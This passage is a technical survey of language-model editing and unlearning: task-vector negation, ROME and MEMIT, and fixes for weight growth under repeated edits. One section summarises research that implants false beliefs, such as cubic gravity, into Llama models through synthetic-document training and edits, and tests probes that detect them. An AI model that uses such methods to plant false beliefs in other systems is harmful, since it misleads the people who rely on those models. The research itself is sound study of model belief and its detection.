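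No single λ is safe for every model. At λ = 1, OpenCLIP lost 27.6 points on the task being removed and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while EVA-CLIP lost 38.2 and 8.1.

Park and Cho also ran ordinary negation on four of the models, with task vectors from rank-4 fine-tuning and λ = 1. Its side effects look very different on the two controls:

| Edit, with the model as its own source | Target points lost | CIFAR-100 points lost | ImageNet points lost |
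| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negation | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Reversed changes, last layer only | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Reversed changes, trained LoRA | 31.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The original CLIP experiments used only ImageNet as a control, which would not have revealed most of the damage here. ImageNet similarly understated the damage from fine-tuning without subtraction. Training on traffic signs lowered accuracy by an average of 30.8 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.4 on ImageNet.

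Another result is evidence against magnitude as the main cause of side effects. In an experiment that added tasks instead of removing them, Park and Cho replaced the table of changes with random numbers of the same overall size. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 33.0 percent with the random numbers and 74.0 percent with the real table. However, they matched the size of the intended changes in behaviour rather than the size of the weight update, so the random edit may have changed the weights more.

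### Sparse and low-rank task vectors

If side effects come from weights that other tasks rely on, the developer can leave those weights unchanged while training the task vector. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, do this with a method called TaLoS. They use the average squared gradient to estimate how sensitive the output is to each weight, then train only the least sensitive 1 to 10 percent. They found that much the same weights are insensitive across tasks. For these weights, g(x) is small on other tasks' inputs, so τ·g(x) should be small too. The update can still teach the target task because the small effects of many weights add up.

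Iurada and colleagues compared negation with several kinds of task vector, using the same 95 percent rule. The table gives accuracy on the task they wanted to remove:

| Task vector from | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | T5-Small | T5-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 47.7 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 | 20.6 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| Fine-tuning in linear form | 11.2 | 10.9 | 44.5 | 41.4 |
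| Linearised LoRA | 17.3 | 19.4 | 55.3 | 48.4 |
| TaLoS | 11.0 | 10.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

On images, subtracting task vectors from TaLoS or fine-tuning in linear form left about half as much target accuracy as subtracting those from ordinary fine-tuning, with a similar loss of accuracy on the control task. This fits the idea that curvature limits ordinary negation, though both methods also change the direction of τ. TaLoS took about a quarter of the time per training step on ViT-B/32.

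Negation was much weaker on the T5 language models. Iurada and colleagues conclude that removing a language task without harming the control is inherently harder. But the T5 control scores barely moved and stayed well above the 95 percent limit, so side effects may not have been the obstacle. The vectors may have been too short, or they may have pointed in an unhelpful direction.

The linearised LoRA row shows that low-rank updates can work for negation but can also fail almost completely. The method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on images but lowered T5-Small's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

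A LoRA's task vector is the product BA, so to negate it the developer must reverse the sign of only one factor. Negating every weight in the adapter file reverses both and changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

### Comparisons on current language models

Negation is one of several methods of unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from a trained language model. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes gradient ascent and its variants as the main methods and task arithmetic as one of a few alternatives. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) still includes negation among the baselines in its benchmark.

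Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer negation to gradient ascent. Gradient ascent maximises a loss that has no upper limit, so there is no maximum at which training would stop, whereas the ordinary fine-tuning used to produce a task vector minimises a loss that can't go below zero. They prove that in logistic regression, training a task vector converges but gradient ascent doesn't. Convergence limits the length of τ but not the harm from subtracting it, which still depends on λ.

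In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models on all the authors and then tried to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. For negation, they fine-tuned the original model on the unwanted data alone and subtracted the resulting task vector from the model fine-tuned on all the data. This is easier than removing toxicity, because the edit is meant to undo part of a known training step and doesn't have to go past the starting model.

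The table gives averages for the 1-billion-parameter model. Extraction strength measures how much of the learned text the model can still reproduce. NPO is a variant of gradient ascent whose steps shrink as training goes on. Here it is combined with training on the authors the model should remember.

| Model | Extraction, unwanted authors | Extraction, other authors | General utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
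| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Never trained on unwanted authors | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 |
| NPO with retained data | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 |
| Negation | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Negation with a multiplier per weight | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |

Negation removed knowledge of the unwanted authors most thoroughly and kept far more general utility than gradient ascent, but it did the most damage to knowledge of the invented authors that the model was meant to retain. It did well on questions about real authors and world facts, so the side effects fell on the knowledge most similar to what was removed. A control task on a distant subject would not detect them.

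Cai and colleagues traced the problem to the third assumption. Among the 30 weights with the largest values in the negated vector, most moved in a direction that increased the loss on the authors to be kept. Their remedy is the last row of the table, which multiplies each entry of τ by

w = g_f²/(g_f² + g_r²)

where g_f and g_r are the loss gradients for that weight on the data to forget and to retain. An entry keeps most of its size if the weight matters mainly to the unwanted data, and shrinks if it matters mainly to the rest.

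Every multiplier is below 1, so the method shortens the vector as well as changing its direction. The table compares it with negation at full strength, so some of the gain could come from the change in magnitude. Cai and colleagues also tried a single multiplier for the whole vector, which changes only its length. The best value gave reasonable results, but they were very sensitive to small changes in it, and separate multipliers still produced a model closer to one that had never seen the data. Direction therefore seems to account for part of the improvement.

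Repeated requests to forget make it harder to choose the magnitude. Wuerkaixi and colleagues used a version of NPO to remove five sets of authors in turn and found that each removal also weakened the model's memory of sets not yet removed. This is a problem for negation because the gradient contains a factor of one over the probability the model gives the text, so fine-tuning on half-forgotten text can produce larger gradients. The task vector can then become longest when the least further forgetting is needed. Their own method lowers the fine-tuning target for partly forgotten text and steers successive task vectors towards different weights. They report that it kept over 95 percent of the model's utility, while some other methods lost all of it.

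### What takes the behaviour's place

Subtracting a task vector specifies which behaviour the model should move away from, but not what it should do instead. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other unlearning methods, including one that scrambles a model's internal representations without guiding how it should behave afterwards.

The coloured-digit experiments show how much the outcome of subtraction can vary. When Li and colleagues reversed the colour clue between the two tasks, adding the first task vector and subtracting the second cut accuracy on the second task to 5.0 percent. With two possible answers, a model that had forgotten the task would score about 50 percent by guessing. This model still distinguished the two classes but usually gave the wrong answer. The first task vector taught the opposite clue and must have caused some of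 this, but nothing in the subtraction kept accuracy from falling below chance.

The natural standard for unlearning on TOFU is a model that never learned the facts. Cai and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of a p-value for its difference from that standard, where 0 is a perfect match. Negation improved the score from −11.8 to −6.2, still a clear difference, while the best version with separate multipliers reached −0.7. The negated model's answers about the forgotten authors scored as readable as before on a gibberish detector. Since the model can no longer reproduce the facts, it presumably makes up many of those answers.

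In the toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues measured how often GPT-2's output was toxic and how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, but not what it wrote in place of the toxic replies. A developer who wants a particular replacement, such as a refusal, has to train the model to produce it or add a vector for that behaviour.

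## Rank-one edits that change one fact

In a rank-one edit, the developer chooses the new answer, which subtracting a task vector doesn't allow. For example, to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, the developer solves an equation for a weight update that produces that answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one matrix in one layer and takes about two seconds to edit GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

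### A matrix as a store of facts

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the token's vector into a new vector k. A second matrix W turns k into Wk, which the layer adds to its running sum.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The vector k is a key that might encode "Space Needle", and Wk is the value that W returns for it, which might encode facts about the Space Needle. (Attention also has keys and values, but these are unrelated.) One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, the matrix

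W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns exactly v₁ for k₁, v₂ for k₂ and so on. Real keys overlap, so real retrieval is only approximate. ROME assumes that training has already found the W with the smallest total squared error.

### Choosing the layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to find out which layers recall facts. They first recorded every internal vector while the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, after which the model usually got the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one of the recorded vectors. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer measures how much that vector matters.

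Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of feed-forward blocks, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6 points. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and they made their edits in layer 18.

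### Computing the update

ROME needs a key and a value for the new fact. For the key k, it runs short random texts ending in the subject's name through the model and averages the keys at the last token. For the value v, it uses gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, to find a vector that makes the new answer likely when substituted for the block's output at that token. The objective also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

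The remaining task is to find a matrix W′ that returns v for k and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V the old values. ROME minimises

‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

W is the best solution without the constraint, so it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a term with an unknown vector Λ, a Lagrange multiplier:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

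Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. The solution is therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

and the requirement that W′k = v fixes Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes which directions the keys usually take and which of their entries tend to be large together. The original training keys are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text. Among all updates that satisfy the constraint, ROME's makes the smallest total squared change to W's outputs on these keys. This limits the layer's average change on ordinary text, but its output for a particular fact can still change a lot.

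### When the edit acts, what it writes and how strongly

For an input x, the edit adds this to the output:

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀx/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

For an input x, the update adds a multiple of v − Wk to the output, in proportion to the dot product of x with C⁻¹k. The denominator makes the fraction exactly 1 when x = k. The values of k, v and C determine the magnitude of the update, so the developer doesn't choose it separately, as they would choose λ in task arithmetic.

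Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 2). The old output Wk is (1, 0), so the edit has to add (0, 2). The denominator is 1, and the update is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0), which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to k, so its output stays at (0, 1). The input (1, 1) overlaps with k, and its output changes by the full (0, 2), from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

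If (1, 1) is a common key, that is a serious side effect. Suppose the old keys were (1, 1) and (0, 1). C then has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the update has rows (0, 0) and (2, −1):

| Input | Output before | After, C = identity | After, C from the old keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

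Using the real C spreads the disturbance over both old keys and halves its sum of squares, from 4 to 2. But it also lengthens the update, from a norm of 2 to √5 (about 2.24). Setting C to the identity always gives the shortest update that satisfies the constraint. ROME's update is longer, but its reading direction disturbs the old keys less, at least in this linear picture.

The developer has some indirect control over magnitude, because the search for v can stop early or penalise large vectors. ROME's search uses weight decay and at most 20 steps. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists an explicit limit for MEMIT, ROME's successor. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the change to the hidden vector can be at most 0.75 times the length of the original.

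### The original scores and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, with each edit made separately:

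| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained network that predicts the update | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9.

In the two fine-tuning rows, limiting the update's magnitude kept the edit from spreading to similar subjects, but also from reaching paraphrases of the same statement. ROME did well on both, which suggests that its advantage comes from the direction of its update. The methods edited different layers, though, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of direction. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer can become more probable than its rival without being what the model writes.

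*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME from one fact at a time to thousands. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and computes one update per layer for all the facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference as a relaxed constraint, since ROME requires the edited layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined squared error on old and new pairs. For one fact in one layer, MEMIT's update has the same direction as ROME's but is multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the example with C as the identity, q is 1, so MEMIT would make half the change and return (1, 1) for the key instead of (1, 2). The overall size of C cancels in ROME but affects MEMIT's update, and the developer sets it to balance old facts against new ones. After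 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 on efficacy, 88.6 on generalisation and 73.7 on specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 on all three.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by running causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then editing each fact in nine different layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, each edit should work best in the layers where restoring the vectors had helped most for that fact.

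Causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. In layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

The first of those percentages probably mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every other layer tested. Those high scores also left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or replaced ROME with other methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help. Across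 these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the update is enough to change the answer, but not that the old fact was stored in that matrix, let alone along that direction.

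### Whether the consequences change too

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. The examples that Meng and colleagues printed include both plausible and implausible inferences from an edited fact. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But when Microsoft was made the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

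Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences systematically. They took 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote questions whose answers should change or stay the same after each edit. They scored only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. These are some of the average accuracies for GPT-2 XL:

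| Kind of question | Example, after the musician Prince gains a new sibling | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect mention of the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 |

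Accuracy was much higher on questions that used another name for the subject, at least 86.8 percent in every setting. The editing methods' average scores across all question types ranged from 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of facts.

ROME's formula suggests why it fails on some of these questions. The key comes from the end of the subject's name, and a GPT-style model processes text from left to right. In the prompt "Prince's mother is", the model computes the key for Prince before it processes the word "mother". The edit therefore writes nearly the same vector whether the rest of the prompt is about his siblings or his mother, so it may also change other facts about him. The edit may have little effect on prompts that start from the new sibling's name or never mention Prince, because their keys are different. ROME's formula can't fully explain these failures, though,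 because MEND doesn't use ROME's keys and scored only 13.6 percent on indirect mentions.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA-7B, the model repeated the original answer in only 20.5 percent. It avoided answering in 45 percent and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5 percent, so the errors don't look like those of an edit that is merely too weak. Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. The models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, so a general inability to reason can't explain ROME's low scores.

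### Testing edits under realistic conditions

Even the edited answer is less reliable than the early scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and edited models to correct their wrong answers. With the usual scoring, six editing methods averaged about 96 percent. When the models had to answer as they would in normal use, the average for Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5 percent. A slightly corrected version of ROME fell from 95.5 to 58.5 percent on the original questions and from 74.4 to 41.1 percent on rephrased ones.

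They traced the drop to the scoring by changing one feature at a time. The table shows ROME's success on Llama-3-8b, where each row keeps the changes in the rows above:

| Change to the test | Question alone | With task instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| The model continues from its own words, not the correct answer's | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 95.4 | 78.3 |
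| The model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 |

The usual scoring cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Without this cutoff, edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. One model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. ROME optimizes its value vector to make the new answer likely, and that objective doesn't include stopping afterwards.

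These results are for single edits. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.1 percent for ROME after 1,000 consecutive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports growing damage to unedited facts.

### Edited facts and trained beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared editing with training on how deeply a model comes to believe a false fact. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods:

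- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one.
- **Editing.** They used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, and split a detailed description of each false fact into many single-sentence edits.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts consistent with the fact. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 LoRA on them.

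One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the models for things like code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether they used the false fact. They also tested whether the belief would hold up by telling the models that they had been trained on something false, asking them to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against it for four turns.

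AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without a coherent belief around it, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. Models given the false facts in a prompt used them but often dropped them when challenged. Models trained on documents used most of the facts and kept to them when challenged, although the least plausible facts were fragile. For example, the model trained on cubic gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

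Slocum and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. When the falsehoods were implanted by training on synthetic documents, the classifiers missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five plausible earlier ones, but caught most of the other falsehoods. Catching a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the synthetic documents may leave other traces.

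The comparison puts editing at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit is designed to replace one answer with another, not to install a long story. It also doesn't test ROME itself. But Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with rank-1 LoRA adapters, which helps show whether rank-one updates are too limited. After one pass through the documents, the beliefs were much weaker than with rank 64, but after ten passes they were strong. This shows that a rank-one update to each matrix is enough, but not that a single rank-one edit could do the same, because a LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

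When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the models still did well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. ROME may have a similar weakness, because it chooses its value from a single statement of the fact with different random text in front of it. Training on varied documents could give the update a better direction. But the ten passes that the rank-1 adapters needed may also have made their updates larger, so this experiment can't separate the effects of direction and magnitude.

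## Weight growth under repeated edits

An edit that works well on a fresh model can fail, or ruin the model, after many other edits. Each ROME edit modifies the matrix left by earlier edits but uses the same C, the summary of typical inputs computed once from Wikipedia text. C gives no extra weight to facts edited since then. A later edit can therefore change the output for an earlier edit's key if the two keys overlap, and these small errors add up.

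### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and found two phases of forgetting. At first, nearly every new ROME edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, they suddenly lost almost everything, including the ability to take new edits. With MEMIT, about a third as many facts were forgotten, and the sudden loss came after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J.

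With ROME, a single edit caused the collapse, and the same edit also ruined the model when made first. Such "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. The edit at which MEMIT collapsed was harmless when made first, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the edits before it.

### The fault behind disabling edits

The 2024 paper called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME, but they came from a fault in its code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixed two keys for the same fact. One, k, is an average over prompts with random text in front. The other, k°, comes from the plain prompt. The code computed

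Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk°)

ROME's derivation uses the same key k throughout, so the update's denominator is (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, a kind of squared length, which is always positive. If the two keys differ, the denominator is a dot product that can come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the update huge.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.05, 1). The denominator is 0.05 instead of 1, so the update is twenty times as large for the same v − Wk°. For the plain prompt, whose key is k°, the overlap of 0.05 with k cancels the denominator and the output is exactly v, so a disabling edit can still succeed on its own fact. For k itself, the edit adds twenty times the intended change. Real keys for the same subject are presumably more alike, but C⁻¹ stretches directions that ordinary keys rarely use, so the denominator can be small even for similar keys.

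Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the denominator, so the small-denominator explanation is an inference from the formula. What they did show is that using one key throughout makes the updates orders of magnitude smaller. Their r-ROME uses k everywhere, and p-ROME uses k° everywhere. These are the scores on GPT-J after 5,000 edits in sequence:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
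| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Both versions prevent the sudden collapse, so the mismatch caused it rather than either key alone. The faulty update and the r-ROME update respond to the same input direction, C⁻¹k, so disabling edits are almost entirely a failure of magnitude.

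r-ROME's repair doesn't stop the gradual damage. r-ROME's specificity was 80.6 when each edit was made separately, but 59.5 after 5,000 edits in a row. The updates also kept growing.

### Why the weights keep growing

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the L1 norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Over a sequence of edits, ROME increased this norm by 317 percent and MEMIT by 61 percent, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 percent. The fine-tuning figure probably understates how far the weights moved, because an update perpendicular to the old weights barely lengthens them.

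The weights keep growing over long sequences of edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with its successor AlphaEdit.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain this as a feedback loop. If C is the identity, one edit changes the squared norm of W to

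‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²)/‖k‖²

The edit replaces the old output Wk with v and leaves the outputs for inputs perpendicular to k unchanged, so the matrix's norm grows whenever v is longer than Wk. In the earlier example with W as the 2 × 2 identity, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 2), the squared norm rises from 2 to 6.

In their measurements, a larger W led to a longer v, and the squared length of v grew faster than that of Wk. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm of W by a roughly constant factor, so it grows exponentially. The norms they recorded during MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J fit this pattern well.

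A large matrix in one layer can shrink the contributions of other layers, because the model normalises the running sum of layer outputs before using it. Suppose two layers contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1. Normalising their sum to length 1 reduces each contribution to 0.71. If edits make the first vector ten times longer, the second's contribution falls to 0.10, although its own layer has not changed.

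Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured this effect in Llama3-8B. Layer 8 originally accounted for about 1 percent of the total length of all the layers' outputs. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7 percent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited together accounted for 85 percent.

They call this growth "importance hacking" and argue that it helps edits succeed by overriding the rest of the model. It may help at first, but long sequences of edits don't need it. Limiting the growth in MEMIT raised efficacy after 10,000 edits from 49.7 to 85.7.

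### Remedies that limit magnitude

That limit is part of their method, ENCORE, which adds to MEMIT's objective a penalty on the squared length of the update. ENCORE also stops the search for v as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one. When Llama3-8B was edited using MEMIT without early stopping, it gave edited facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training. ENCORE kept performance on other tasks close to the original through 10,000 edits.

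The length penalty also turns the update's reading direction from C⁻¹k towards k, because it adds a multiple of the identity matrix to C in the formula.

Editing Anchor Compression, the method of Xu, Ma and colleagues, shortens v instead. It scores each entry of v by its size times its gradient, sets the low-scoring entries to zero, and retrains the rest with a penalty on large values. They report that it preserved over 70 percent of the models' general abilities, though these still declined over long sequences of edits.

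Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), the remedy in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, is simpler. It rescales every v to a fixed length τ, the typical length of v in trial edits to the unedited model:

v ← τv/‖v‖

If W has grown so much that Wk is longer than τ, the next edit shrinks the matrix. On Llama3-8B, with one fact per edit, MEMIT collapsed at 1,500 edits with NAS, up from 400 without it. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without NAS but lasted through all 20,877 CounterFact edits with it. Single edits worked about as well with NAS as without it.

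NAS keeps the direction of v but changes the direction of the update. In the example, τ = 1 shortens v from (1, 2) to about (0.45, 0.89). The update then adds v − Wk = (−0.55, 0.89) to the edited column of W instead of (0, 2), which is shorter but points 32 degrees away from the original update. The column turns without changing length. The success of NAS is therefore good evidence that weight growth does harm, but it doesn't show that shortening the updates would be enough.

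### Remedies that limit direction

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts which inputs an edit responds to. Let K₀ hold the keys of knowledge to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection P that removes the directions those keys use, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For example, if the preserved keys use only the second coordinate, P sets the second column of the update to zero. The protection is only approximate, since K₀ comes from sample text and can't include all the knowledge stored in the model.

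Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues report that AlphaEdit can make up to 3,000 edits before seriously damaging the model. This result can't be attributed to the direction of the edits alone, because AlphaEdit also reduced the growth of the weights from more than tenfold to twofold.

O-Edit (Cai and Cao, 2024) pushes each update's output directions to be perpendicular to those of earlier edits and to the main directions of a gradient computed on Wikipedia text. A stricter version, O-Edit+, removes any remaining overlap after computing the update. With MEMIT as the base method, O-Edit+ kept 79 percent of 1,500 edits on Llama3-8B, compared with 18 percent for MEMIT alone. Performance on other tasks still fell as edits accumulated.

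### Preserving the angles between weights

Some newer methods try to preserve the angles between a matrix's weight vectors. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) scaled each row of the matrix to length one and measured how evenly the rows were spread over the unit sphere. Across six editing methods, sharp changes in this measure coincided with failing edits.

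They also proved that, for small updates and perpendicular inputs, a large change in the measure forces a change in the outputs. The reverse isn't true, because rotating all the rows together can change every output while preserving every angle between the rows.

Their method, SPHERE, finds the input directions to which W responds most strongly and removes most or all of the update along them. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit with SPHERE achieved 52.9 percent efficacy, compared with 4.4 percent for AlphaEdit alone. Efficacy here counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than the usual test. SPHERE also kept the model's general abilities near their original level. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the comparison stopped at 5,000 edits because further editing caused severe collapse with every method.

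SPHERE reduces changes in the angles between rows but does not rule them out. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a strict constraint in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. Their method, MOSE, replaces W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix. As in orthogonal fine-tuning, this preserves the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. It also preserves the singular values, but the angles between rows can change.

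To find R, they minimise

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK − V‖²

where K and V hold the new keys and values, and λ sets how strongly to protect old outputs. A singular value decomposition gives the exact solution. Since R can't change the length of Wk, the edit can only turn the old output towards v. In the earlier example, the closest it can get to (1, 2) is (0.45, 0.89), the same output as NAS gives with τ = 1.

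After 4,000 single edits to Llama3-8B, MOSE scored 98.9 percent on edited CounterFact facts and 89.7 percent on unrelated ones, while AlphaEdit scored 90.2 and 78.3. The orthogonal matrix may not explain the whole difference, because MOSE also chooses which layer to edit for each fact and changes the two neighbouring layers. Xu, Ma and colleagues found that editing one fixed layer worked less well.

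The number of edits each method sustains depends heavily on the test. These are the longest sequences on Llama3-8B:

| Method | What it limits | Edits | Facts per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENCORE | length of the update | 10,000 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | length of v | 20,877 | 1 |
| O-Edit+ | directions written | 1,500 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit with SPHERE | directions read | 15,000 | 100 |
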